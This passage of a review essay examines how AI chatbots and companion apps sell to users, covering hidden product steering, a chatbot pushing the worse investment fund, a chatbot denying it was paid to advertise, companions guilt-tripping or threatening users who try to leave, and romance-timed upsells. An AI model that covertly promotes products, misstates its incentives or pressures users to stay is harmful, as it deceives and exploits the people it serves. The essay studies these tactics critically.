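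After the researchers explained what had happened, the share of people keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, meaning that roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The fall was just as large in the labelled group, who had known all along which books were sponsored. They may not have understood until then how the chatbot was promoting those books, or they may have reacted to the explanation itself, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation.

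The five conditions did not vary the participant's relationship with the chatbot. Everyone was using it for the first time, and the typical participant finished the study in about 11 minutes. The results show how well an unfamiliar chatbot can sell, but not whether a companion would sell more or whether its persuasion would be harder to notice.

### Playing down the rivals

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots sold the books. They listed eleven techniques and had three AI models mark each one that appeared in a book's description, counting it only when all three agreed. In the unlabelled persuasion group, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes far more often than other books. They rarely made claims that the catalogue showed to be false.

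The techniques most closely associated with a sale were used on the unsponsored books. The chatbots attached caveats and warnings to these books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points, and gave them perfunctory descriptions more often, by 42 points. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. A reader who saw a warm paragraph about one novel and a single line about the next could easily conclude that the chatbot simply had less to say in favor of the second.

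This analysis is weaker than the comparison between groups, because the chatbots chose their own techniques during each conversation. A reader who had already lost interest in a book might have prompted the chatbot's caveat about it. But the results for the concealed version fit the same explanation, since the gap in perfunctory descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8 and the chatbot sold less. Differences in technique accounted statistically for a little over half of the lost sales.

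### How many people notice

Detection accuracy was low in the persuasion group mostly because people noticed nothing, rather than because they sensed some bias but blamed the wrong products. Only 22.3% reported any steering, but 80% of the products they named were sponsored. With concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported steering. The published figures imply that roughly 10% of people also reported it when the chatbot had described all the books neutrally, and those people were not much better than chance at naming the sponsored ones. Some of the people who reported steering under concealed persuasion would therefore probably have reported it even if the chatbot had been neutral.

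The 35.1% in the labelled group is harder to interpret. Anyone who read the labels could have named the sponsored books, but the survey asked for the names only if people first said they had noticed bias or steering. Someone who saw the labels and thought the advice was fair would have answered no and scored zero. The figure is therefore a better measure of how many people took the labels as evidence of biased advice than of how many saw them.

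People detected steering much more often in an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024). A shopping assistant built on GPT-4 asked people about their preferences and subtly steered them towards one of two products in a hypothetical choice. About 61% noticed. The steering was probably easier to spot with two products than in a catalogue of thousands, and some people would suspect any shopping assistant of trying to influence them.

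Noticing the steering didn't protect those people very well. Across the whole sample, reversing its direction would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The effect was smaller but still clear among people who had noticed. This is consistent with the persuasion knowledge model, which allows that people can recognise a pitch and still go along with it.

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied a chatbot that placed adverts in its answers to everyday requests. The researchers told 179 people that the study was assessing the chatbot's personality, and had them spend about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. The chatbot built a profile of each person from what they typed. For some participants, it mentioned a product wherever one was even remotely relevant, nearly eight times per conversation on average. Some of these people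 also saw a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained an advert.

About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link never noticed it, and at most four clicked on it. Participants often noticed the products without realising that they were being advertised. Several assumed that the chatbot had mentioned LinkedIn and Coursera, an online education company, because they were popular and trustworthy. Others thought the links to advertised products were references. These misunderstandings may help explain why people rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful when it included unlabelled adverts than when it included none. Its ratings fell when the "Sponsored" link was added.

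The groups were small, with about 30 people for each combination of model and advertising, and nobody had to buy anything. Two of the researchers, Tang and Shin (2026), write in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that the adverts influenced people's product choices. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that many people said the chatbot had influenced them.

Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Those using a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had instructed to promote pricier items spent over a euro more on average than those using ordinary search. They did not get better-rated clothes and did not notice the steering. They also trusted the chatbot less than the other shoppers trusted search, so a seller may not need much trust to raise spending.

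Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also increased spending because they tended to suggest well-known brands, though the increase was smaller. Nobody had paid for those suggestions, so a label for paid content would not have applied to them.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Two novels may both be good, so it is hard to say whether readers who chose a sponsored one lost anything. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) instead used a choice that had a right answer. Their 2,300 participants acted as investors and first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index and differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value.

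Which fund is better depends only on the size of the payment. For someone investing 50 units, the part left after fees is:

- Fund A: (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7
- Fund B: (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7

For someone investing 100 units, the order reverses:

- Fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2
- Fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2

The index then multiplies both results by the same amount, so the better fund stays ahead whether the market rises or falls. Fund A is better for payments of up to 66 units and Fund B for larger ones. The calculation is simple once laid out, but only 63.7% of investors chose the better fund without advice.

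Greubel and colleagues gave other investors a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini and randomly assigned it to promote either the better fund or the worse one. The chatbot appeared to some of these investors as a neutral AI adviser. Others learned that it came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose. A further group consulted human advisers who would earn £2.50 if the investor picked a particular fund, and these investors also knew there was a bonus.

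| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional human adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Disclosing the bank's interest had no detectable effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better one was 0.8 percentage points higher with the disclosure, with a plausible range from about −7 to 9. The disclosure may have helped a little, but it cannot have undone most of the 29-point fall that the neutral chatbot caused.

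The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than the lay advisers, whether promoting the better fund or the worse one. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors consulted one. When professionals promoted the worse fund, their advice was nearly as damaging as the chatbot's, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Being able to choose well unaided did not protect people either. Among investors for whom Fund B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 47.9% did when the bank's chatbot promoted Fund A. Most investors sent their adviser only one to three messages, so the chatbot had this effect without anything like a relationship.

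However, choosing the worse fund cost an investor who put in 100 units only about 6p at the index's average growth rate, and nobody could expect to lose much more than 9p. People may have thought the amount too small to justify a minute of arithmetic. More of them might check if a pension were at stake. A different chatbot could help. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to find the better fund, without instructing it to promote one, it chose correctly in 99% of tests.

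### Why a label can fail

A label can fail because nobody sees it, as with the link in the corner of the screen in *GenAI Advertising*. This is partly a design problem, which a company could address with a bigger label. But more than half of the participants who chose a book chose a sponsored one, even though they were given a warning and prominent labels.

The label on a sponsored product doesn't show how the chatbot's wording favours it. Suppose the person who has slept badly since a break-up is choosing between two mattresses, and would give each of them 7 out of 10 after reading impartial descriptions. The chatbot's praise raises the sponsored mattress to 8, and its caveats lower the other one to 5. The user sees the label and takes 2 points off the sponsored mattress to allow for salesmanship. It still scores higher, by 6 to 5, because nothing on the screen prompts the user to add 2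 points to the other mattress. Salvi and colleagues found that the labels barely changed the chatbots' use of caveats and perfunctory descriptions. Occasionally, a chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

A company can also influence a choice before its chatbot names any product. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated a shopping assistant that asked one question before recommending one of two products. When instructed to ask about the sponsor's advantage and leave out the rival's, the assistant recommended the sponsor's product more often, by 30 percentage points. If the sponsor makes the coolest mattress, the chatbot might ask whether the user gets hot at night and never mention back pain. Its recommendation could then follow honestly from the user's answer. Li's customers were simulated, and a milder commercial instruction did not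 have this effect, so the result shows only that the method can work.

People who know that an adviser has an interest also don't necessarily discount its advice correctly. In the fund experiment, the bank's chatbot promoted a randomly chosen fund, so its recommendation contained no information about which was better. The ideal response was to ignore it and compare the fees. On average across good and bad advice, 62.6% of investors with the chatbot chose the better fund, about the same as the 63.7% of investors without an adviser.

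The investors could not have known that from the disclosure, which did not reveal which choice would earn the bank its bonus or how large the bonus was. Real advisers often have a financial stake in good products, so someone who rejects every paid recommendation will reject some good ones. To discount advice properly, people need to know which option the payment favors and how often advisers put it ahead of the customer's interests. They can learn only the first from a "Sponsored" label.

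More specific disclosures may work better than a plain AI label. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's research, a political chatbot lost half of its effect when people saw its instructions. A label that only identified it as AI made no difference, although nearly 98% of those who saw the label remembered it. Almost everyone already knew that they were talking to a machine, and about 30% of the people who had seen no label falsely remembered one.

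The card that worked quoted the chatbot's instructions, which set out the position it would argue for and its method, and told it to hide its purpose. An equivalent card for a companion might say that the company has told the chatbot to recommend a certain mattress whenever the user mentions sleep. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test which part of the card mattered. People may find it easier to argue back about politics than about mattresses, and someone who saw the same card every evening would probably stop reading it.

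Labels could still help indirectly, by changing where companies put adverts. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers that differed only in the position of an advert. The more visible positions tended to be less popular. When the advert was labelled, people's preference shifted towards putting it after the answer. Having to label adverts therefore gives a company more reason to keep them apart from its advice, where they are easier to ignore.

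### What a bond could change

Trust might make people less suspicious of a companion than of a chatbot they have just met. In a small survey reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), one respondent feared that people miss hidden adverts because they trust AI. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people saw less risk in dealing with warmer chatbots, and other research in which they forgave humanlike chatbots' mistakes more readily. Someone who believes a companion cares about them may not consider that a company could have paid for its advice.

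Familiarity might instead help users notice advertising. Tang and Shin suggest watching for a sudden shift in tone or intent as a sign of it. Someone who has used a companion for three months knows how it usually talks, and so would be more likely than a new user to notice if it began praising a mattress brand. But this advantage would disappear if the companion had recommended products from the start, because sales talk would be part of how it normally talks.

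No experiment has directly tested whether a relationship with a chatbot helps or hinders people in spotting adverts, so both effects are conjecture. *Consumer Responses to Generative AI Chatbots Versus Search Engines for Product Evaluation* (2025) measured the strength of people's relationship with a search tool, and its participants thought a chatbot's results were less biased than a search engine's. But the researchers used the relationship measure to explain which tool people preferred and how much they would disclose to it, and did not examine whether it affected their ability to spot adverts.

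Trust in a chatbot may do little to reduce suspicion of concealed selling, because few people notice it anyway. When the book chatbot concealed its persuasion, only 14.6% of people reported any steering, compared with an implied rate of roughly 10% for the neutral chatbot. Even if trust eliminated that difference, only about one more person in twenty would miss the selling. Trust could reduce suspicion more when the selling is open, or when a label would otherwise put people on their guard.

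Trust and familiarity could also cancel each other out. Psychologists distinguish between how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they become suspicious. Suppose a user finds some of a chatbot's replies odder than others. On an invented scale of oddness, ordinary replies average 0 and sales pitches average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The thresholds below are also invented.

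| | Average oddness of a pitch | User becomes suspicious above | Pitches caught | Ordinary replies wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 1.0 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Trusting user | 1.0 | 2.0 | 16% | 2% |
| Trusting and familiar user | 1.5 | 2.0 | 31% | 2% |

A long-standing user of a companion chatbot might catch the same share of sales pitches as a new user, even if the bond has made that user more trusting as well as more perceptive, because the two effects can cancel out. A researcher who counted only the pitches caught would wrongly conclude that the bond had changed nothing. The difference would show up only in false alarms, when users suspect a pitch that isn't there, so an experiment would also need conversations in which nobody is selling anything.

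The longer people use a chatbot, the more chances they also have to notice a concealed pitch. Someone with a 5% chance of spotting each pitch would have a 79% chance of spotting at least one in thirty, if the chances were independent. The true figure is probably lower, since someone who misses the first pitch is likely to miss the next for the same reason. Researchers could measure this with a design like the one in *Persuasion at First Sight*, in which Ischen, Araujo and colleagues had people use a virtual assistant repeatedly over 15 days to study how trust and persuasion affect each other.

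A suspicious user can also ask the companion whether somebody is paying it. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, about 18 people questioned the chatbot about its adverts, far more than clicked on the "Sponsored" link. Several told it to stop, and GPT-4o complied better than the older GPT-3.5. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. To someone who confides in a chatbot, its answer about payment may matter more than any label, and a false denial would be more misleading than having no label.

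### Software that looks for adverts

Software might detect adverts that users miss. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained programs on about 33,000 answers from AI search services. A language model had inserted an advert into roughly a third of them. They then tested the programs on adverts written by other models and in other styles, as if advertisers were trying to avoid detection. Programs that located the advertised product in the text were very effective and mostly still worked on the new styles. Simpler programs, light enough to run on a phone, were much easier to fool. A research competition, Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, also asks entrants to rewrite answers to remove the adverts.

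A different approach is to make the chatbot present the alternatives fairly. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve language models whose instructions gently favoured a sponsored product, and found that a short request for a table stopped them from recommending it. A table may help because it calls for the same details about every product, which makes it harder to dismiss a rival in one line. However, the experiment involved no human shoppers, and a company could write firmer instructions.

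All of this software works from the text of an answer, which doesn't show whether anyone paid for it. A companion might recommend a mattress in the same words because it suits the user or because the manufacturer has paid. The programs that Heineking and colleagues tested learned to recognise promotional writing, which would help with an advert inserted into a finished answer. They would have much less evidence to detect if the company had told its chatbot to say little about other mattresses.

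## How companion apps keep and charge their users

The main product of a dedicated companion app is the companion itself, and the seller is the company that runs the app. Users therefore don't have to work out whether another company has paid for a recommendation. It is harder for them to tell whether the app's owner is helped to keep or charge them when a companion says it is sad to see them go, or suddenly asks for a more intimate conversation.

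De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, note that sessions on companion apps are as long as those on gaming platforms, but that the apps lose many of their users over time. They studied the moment when a user tries to end a conversation.

### How apps answer a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of real conversations for about 60 farewell expressions. They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early general chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of the two companion sets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. A farewell shows that the user is about to leave, at a point when the app can still reply.

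The researchers audited six apps to see how their companions reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o write the user's side of a casual chat, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They ran 200 chats per app, 1,200 in all, and two researchers independently sorted the companions' replies to the farewells.

In the five ordinary companion apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one of six tactics to prolong the conversation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used these tactics.

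The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were claiming that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing for an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physically holding the user back. A few replies carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

The audit shows that these replies are common, but it doesn't show that anyone designed them. The researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and on Character.AI users write the characters. A character may cling because its creator wanted it to be possessive. A language model may also have learned to cling from fiction, or from training that rewarded longer conversations. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause to future research, although elsewhere they write that some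 platforms "actively exploit" farewells.

Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave, but the reason is unclear because Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose, its underlying model and its lack of paid add-ons. Among the other five, the source of income doesn't predict the result very well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates and Chai had the lowest.

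Most conversations contain no farewell, so users meet these tactics in fewer than 37% of their conversations. If 12% of conversations include a farewell and 37.4% of those get such a reply, the tactics appear in about one conversation in 22. For the longest conversations, the rate would be nearer one in five. These estimates are rough because the farewell rates and the audit mostly come from different apps.

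### What keeps people talking

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a GPT-4 chatbot written to sound like a companion. Each participant sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

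All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the neutral one. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a single exchange from a fictional companion app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows results from both experiments.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
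|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline result is that the "before you go" hook raised engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is for messages, and it is so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none. Time spent rose by about five times and words by about six. In absolute terms, the hook kept people about 80 seconds longer and led them to send three or four more messages of roughly five words each.

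Unsurprisingly, people reply when somebody says they have one more thing to say. But their reason for staying matters, because a company could defend a tactic that simply made conversations more enjoyable. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hook stayed to find out what they were missing. They rated their curiosity about what Jessie would say at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for people who received a neutral goodbye. Both groups rated their expected enjoyment of continuing at about 57.

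Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. People who felt angry wrote more but did not stay longer, which suggests short rebukes more than renewed interest. This evidence is weaker because it depends on a statistical analysis of feelings that people reported afterwards. Guilt explained none of the effect, perhaps because people felt little guilt about leaving a chatbot they had met only 15 minutes earlier.

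Politeness also seems to have kept some people in the conversation. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. One person, told that they could not go, offered to come back after eight that evening. People in older experiments were also polite to a computer and later denied it.

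The hook also appeared to do the company little harm. People who read it were no more inclined to quit, complain publicly or sue than those who read a neutral goodbye, even though they recognised it as more manipulative. But replies in which the companion grabbed the user's arm or claimed to exist only for them raised the intention to quit by 24 to 28 points.

Those readers saw the hook once, in someone else's conversation. A companion that had one more thing to say every night for three months would probably become tiresome, especially if what it said was seldom worth hearing. The hook might then stop working or drive people away.

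### Five minutes and fifteen minutes

In their second experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the hook works better after a longer conversation, as it should if manipulation depends on a relationship. Half of the participants talked to Jessie for five minutes and half for fifteen before receiving either the hook or a neutral goodbye. The hook worked equally well in both groups.

This result was reasonably precise. If people's times varied as much as in the first experiment, the data rule out a difference of more than about 20 seconds between the two groups, while the effect itself was about 80 seconds. A company can therefore keep people for another minute without a bond or even a long chat.

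But the result gives little evidence of what a bond would add. People who have talked to a chatbot for fifteen minutes have not yet formed a bond with it, and ten extra minutes are a poor substitute for three months of conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, people's sadness at ending a conversation kept growing for weeks.

The researchers also tested length only with the hook, which works through curiosity, and people can be curious about what a stranger has to say. Attachment should matter more for a message such as "please don't leave, I need you", which assumes that the user cares. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that such appeals should hold more attached people for longer, because they have more at stake when a companion appears distressed. This is plausible but still only a prediction. The needy message was the weakest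 of the five among strangers, but it could turn out to be the strongest among attached users.

### Extra time and extra income

Nobody in these experiments bought anything, and 80 seconds of attention is worth very little on its own. If the hook worked every night and let the app show one more advert each time, the app would earn about 75 cents more per user each month at ChatGPT's spring advertising price of 2.5 cents a view. It would earn nothing extra from subscribers who see no adverts.

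De Freitas and colleagues measured the tactics' effect only on the rest of one conversation, and didn't check whether anybody came back the next day. The tactics would be worth much more if they stopped people from leaving for good, but someone who stays another minute out of curiosity may still cancel the following week.

If free users have a daily message allowance, a companion that draws out three or four more messages also brings them closer to being asked to pay. One young woman described something like this in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026). She said her AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back and then had to pay for more.

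### Companions that resist being left

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with a chatbot as young adults, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. Some had used dedicated companion apps, and others had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Ten were still in the relationship.

Several participants described companions that were hard to leave. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but she began to doubt the decision during her farewell conversation with her companion. A man who wanted to give up Kindroid went back because its characters moved so realistically. Another participant's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, no matter how often she swore that she did.

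When a user tried to end her relationship with a Character.AI chatbot because it was possessive, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. Another user had created the chatbot, basing it on a character in a novel who had a mental illness. The company chose to offer it to the public, but that is different from programming a companion to threaten suicide when a customer leaves.

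The researchers advertised for participants on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and also approached people who had posted publicly about their relationships. This is a sensible way to find people with a lot to say, but it doesn't reliably show how common their experiences are, because people who tried a companion for a month and deleted it are unlikely to have come forward. The participants also chose which conversations to share. Chen and Hiniker describe the companions as designed to keep their users, but the interviews can only show how the companions behaved.

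Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the apps more systematically in *Playing Games with My Heart*, though their audit does not show how the apps affect people. In November 2025, they opened new accounts on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They followed a script from sign-up to cancellation and told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app.

When users said they wanted to cancel, most of the companions expressed sadness or asked them to justify the decision. Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel "our chats", and Nomi's begged them not to go, saying it valued their friendship. These were single messages to people who had just signed up, but they add evidence about users who threaten to stop paying, rather than just log off for the night.

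### Selling more of the companion

Rauh and colleagues also recorded how the apps charge, and counted 276 dark patterns, which are interface features that benefit the company at the user's expense. Many were common app design tricks, such as a large "subscribe" button with a tiny cross for declining. All five apps used their own virtual currencies, which make it harder for users to keep track of real money and tend to leave them with a balance too small to spend.

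Other features made use of the user's relationship with the companion. Paradot told users that their companion was forming memories of them, then showed an upgrade offer when they tried to read those memories. Linky, Paradot and Replika gave the relationship a level that rose with use and unlocked features such as greater intimacy. Replika showed the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screen, and the avatar seemed pleased when the user bought something for it.

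The researchers found it hard to say where selling became unfair. For each app, two of them independently reviewed the later stages, and reviewers disagreed about whether a thank-you message after a purchase counted as a dark pattern. Shopkeepers also thank their customers, but a companion's gratitude is part of what the user has paid for, so it can act as a small reward for spending.

Using romance to sell upgrades has drawn the most complaints. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 reviews of Replika posted on Google's app store between 2017 and 2023. Among the negative ones they found 800 complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. In 93 of these, users described romantic or sexual talk followed by an offer of a paid subscription. Some received a blurred, apparently sexual picture that they could unblur only by upgrading. One reviewer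 got such a prompt after six messages, with the explanation that the companion had missed them.

Harassment complaints of all kinds never exceeded about 3% of a month's reviews, and the 93 that mentioned a sales offer make up about one in 1,700 reviews. These figures don't measure how often the app made such offers, because the researchers left out very short and very long reviews, and people who accepted the offer happily had no reason to complain. Complaints did follow changes to the product, surging around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and falling after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023.

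In January 2025, three campaign groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. They allege that Luka's adverts promised emotional and therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research and used testimonials from people who don't exist (Tech Justice Law Project, *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, 2025). They also allege that Replika's humanlike design makes users emotionally dependent and costs some of them money. Encode, one of the three, described the app as engineered to exploit people for "their time, money, and personal data".

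Two of the allegations concern the timing of sales offers. Chow (2025) reported in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that, according to the groups, Replika sent users a blurred "romantic" picture and offered them the premium version when they clicked on it. The groups also say that its companions brought up the premium version at especially emotional or sexual points in a conversation. These remain allegations, although the 93 reviews independently describe much the same thing as the first.

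Replika charged for romantic features, so an upgrade offer during a sexual conversation could have come from a simple rule that displayed the price whenever a conversation became sexual, without anyone having studied the user's feelings. That rule wouldn't explain an offer in the middle of an upsetting conversation about a break-up, when the user hasn't asked for anything behind the paywall. If the complaint is right about those offers, they look more like an attempt to sell to people when they are vulnerable. The company's logs could settle the question because they would show what triggered each offer.

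Replika did not respond to Chow's repeated requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier answered some related criticisms by saying that nobody can anticipate everything people say in a chat, and that the technology had improved a great deal. Her answer is fair when a language model makes an unexpected remark, but weaker for complaints about blurred pictures, because somebody had to build the feature that blurs them and charges users to see them clearly.

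Replika's website says that users can "teach" their companion, for instance by marking down bad replies or choosing to be friends, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Replika AI chatbot allegedly engages in sexual harassment including toward minors*. But in 85 of the 800 complaints that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, users said that such measures had failed. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reports that Luka, the company behind Replika, said it had never intended the app for erotic roleplay, while users pointed to adverts that had promised sexual relationships.

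### What attached users spend

There are some signs that attachment leads users to spend more. *Replika your money or your wife* (2023), a post on a personal blog, reports Kuyda as saying that most of Replika's subscribers had a romantic relationship with their companion. However, users had to subscribe to get a romantic companion, so the figure doesn't show whether they became attached before or after they paid.

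Some users describe becoming attached first and paying afterwards. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. One user kept renewing a paid plan after becoming attached, because losing access felt unbearable. Another, curious how a new companion would develop, was considering spending money they didn't really have. The researchers did not verify anyone's age, and the posts come from discussions of relationships with chatbots and overreliance on them, so they provide good examples but don't show what is typical.

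Some attached users think the money is well spent. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, an autistic man whose companion told him about family troubles like his own, said it helped his mental health and was worth the $40. The companion's troubles were invented, but he may have known that and found them comforting anyway. A company that sells people a comfort they value, at a price they understand, is much easier to defend than one that charges them to end an argument its chatbot started.

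A company can also profit from a bond it never meant to create. Namvarpour and colleagues recall that when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the usual menu, and users who had grown attached to the older model's personality protested. OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back for paying users, so people who had bonded with it on the free plan had to pay a monthly fee to use it again. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people subscribed for that reason.

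No public data link users' attachment to their spending. The FTC has asked companion companies for their income by source and details of their free and subscription versions, but income totals alone would not provide that link. Heavy spenders might be more attached because they have paid for a better companion, or they might just have more money.

A company could get a clearer answer by offering the paid voice tier to everyone at the same price, but choosing at random whether the offer comes from the companion at one in the morning or appears on a plain screen the next day. If more people bought after the late-night offer, and the difference was largest among the most attached users, that would be good evidence that the relationship with the companion led to some of the sales. The company should also count how many people had cancelled a month later, since some late-night buyers may soon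 have regretted the purchase.

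## When selling through a friend is manipulation

If a company found that lonely users bought more from their companion at one in the morning, that wouldn't by itself show that the company had wronged them. Shops also sell more umbrellas when it rains, without wronging their customers. Calling the late-night offer manipulation is a moral complaint, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* separates that question from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong.

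Most accounts distinguish manipulation from both force and the honest giving of reasons, but they differ on whether it has to be hidden and whether someone has to intend it. Both questions matter here because a companion chatbot can pressure a user openly, and it can do so without anyone at the company having planned it.

### Influence that people cannot see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to autonomy, meaning people's ability to run their own lives for their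 own reasons.

A hidden paid recommendation for a mattress seems worse than an advert for the same mattress because users can't take into account a payment they don't know about. They may follow the manufacturer's reasons while believing that those reasons are the companion's, or their own.

It is less clear how much of the influence must be hidden for it to count as manipulation. A plain label leaves part of it hidden, because the label doesn't show how the chatbot plays down rival products, as the one in the book experiment did. But if using any undisclosed technique counted as manipulation, nearly all advertising would be manipulative, since few viewers know why a tune or a colour makes them like a car.

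Open pressure is a harder problem for the hidden-influence account. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, pointed out that people can know someone is tempting them or playing on their feelings, and the tactic may still be manipulative and work. When a companion chatbot begs its user not to log off, its aim is obvious. A defender of the account can answer that the user still makes the decision, perhaps for a bad reason, and that the begging is wrong for some reason other than manipulation. That answer is consistent, but it leaves many of the ugliest replies in companion apps outside the definition of manipulation.

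### Leading someone astray

In his own account, Noggle compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers, for belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

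In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off, so that she becomes anxious and gives in. He says nothing false, but the layoffs have no bearing on the decision. A companion that brought up a user's former partner just before recommending a mattress would do much the same. The break-up would be more relevant if the companion were recommending the paid voice tier, because that tier offers company at night.

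On this account, appeals to emotion can also be harmless. Describing starving children vividly so that someone gives their suffering its proper weight isn't manipulation. If someone had ignored insomnia for months, a companion chatbot could urge them with feeling to see a doctor, and that wouldn't be manipulation either.

Noggle defines the ideal settings as the ones the influencer believes are ideal. Noggle chose this rule to match lying, since people who sincerely say something false are mistaken but not lying. It follows that a sincere advertiser doesn't manipulate anyone, although Noggle briefly questions whether sincere advertisers exist.

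A company could test a thousand wordings of a chatbot's offer and keep the one that sells best, without knowing that it works by making users feel guilty. If the chatbot has no intentions of its own, nobody has tried to lead anyone astray, so on Noggle's account there is no manipulation until someone at the company learns why the wording works and keeps it anyway. I think this counts against the account, because the user is in the same position before and after that discovery.

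Noggle also thought manipulation was hard to prove, because we would need to know what the influencer believed and felt. Companies leave better evidence of this than friends do. If a chatbot's persona includes an instruction to offer the paid tier when the user sounds lonely, someone wrote that instruction, and the company can look it up.

### A fair chance to decide

Sunstein (2015) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity to think a decision through. The word "sufficiently" makes manipulation a matter of degree, from subliminal advertising at the manipulative end to a warning about deer on the road at the other. A common sign of manipulation is that people justifiably feel betrayed when they learn what happened.

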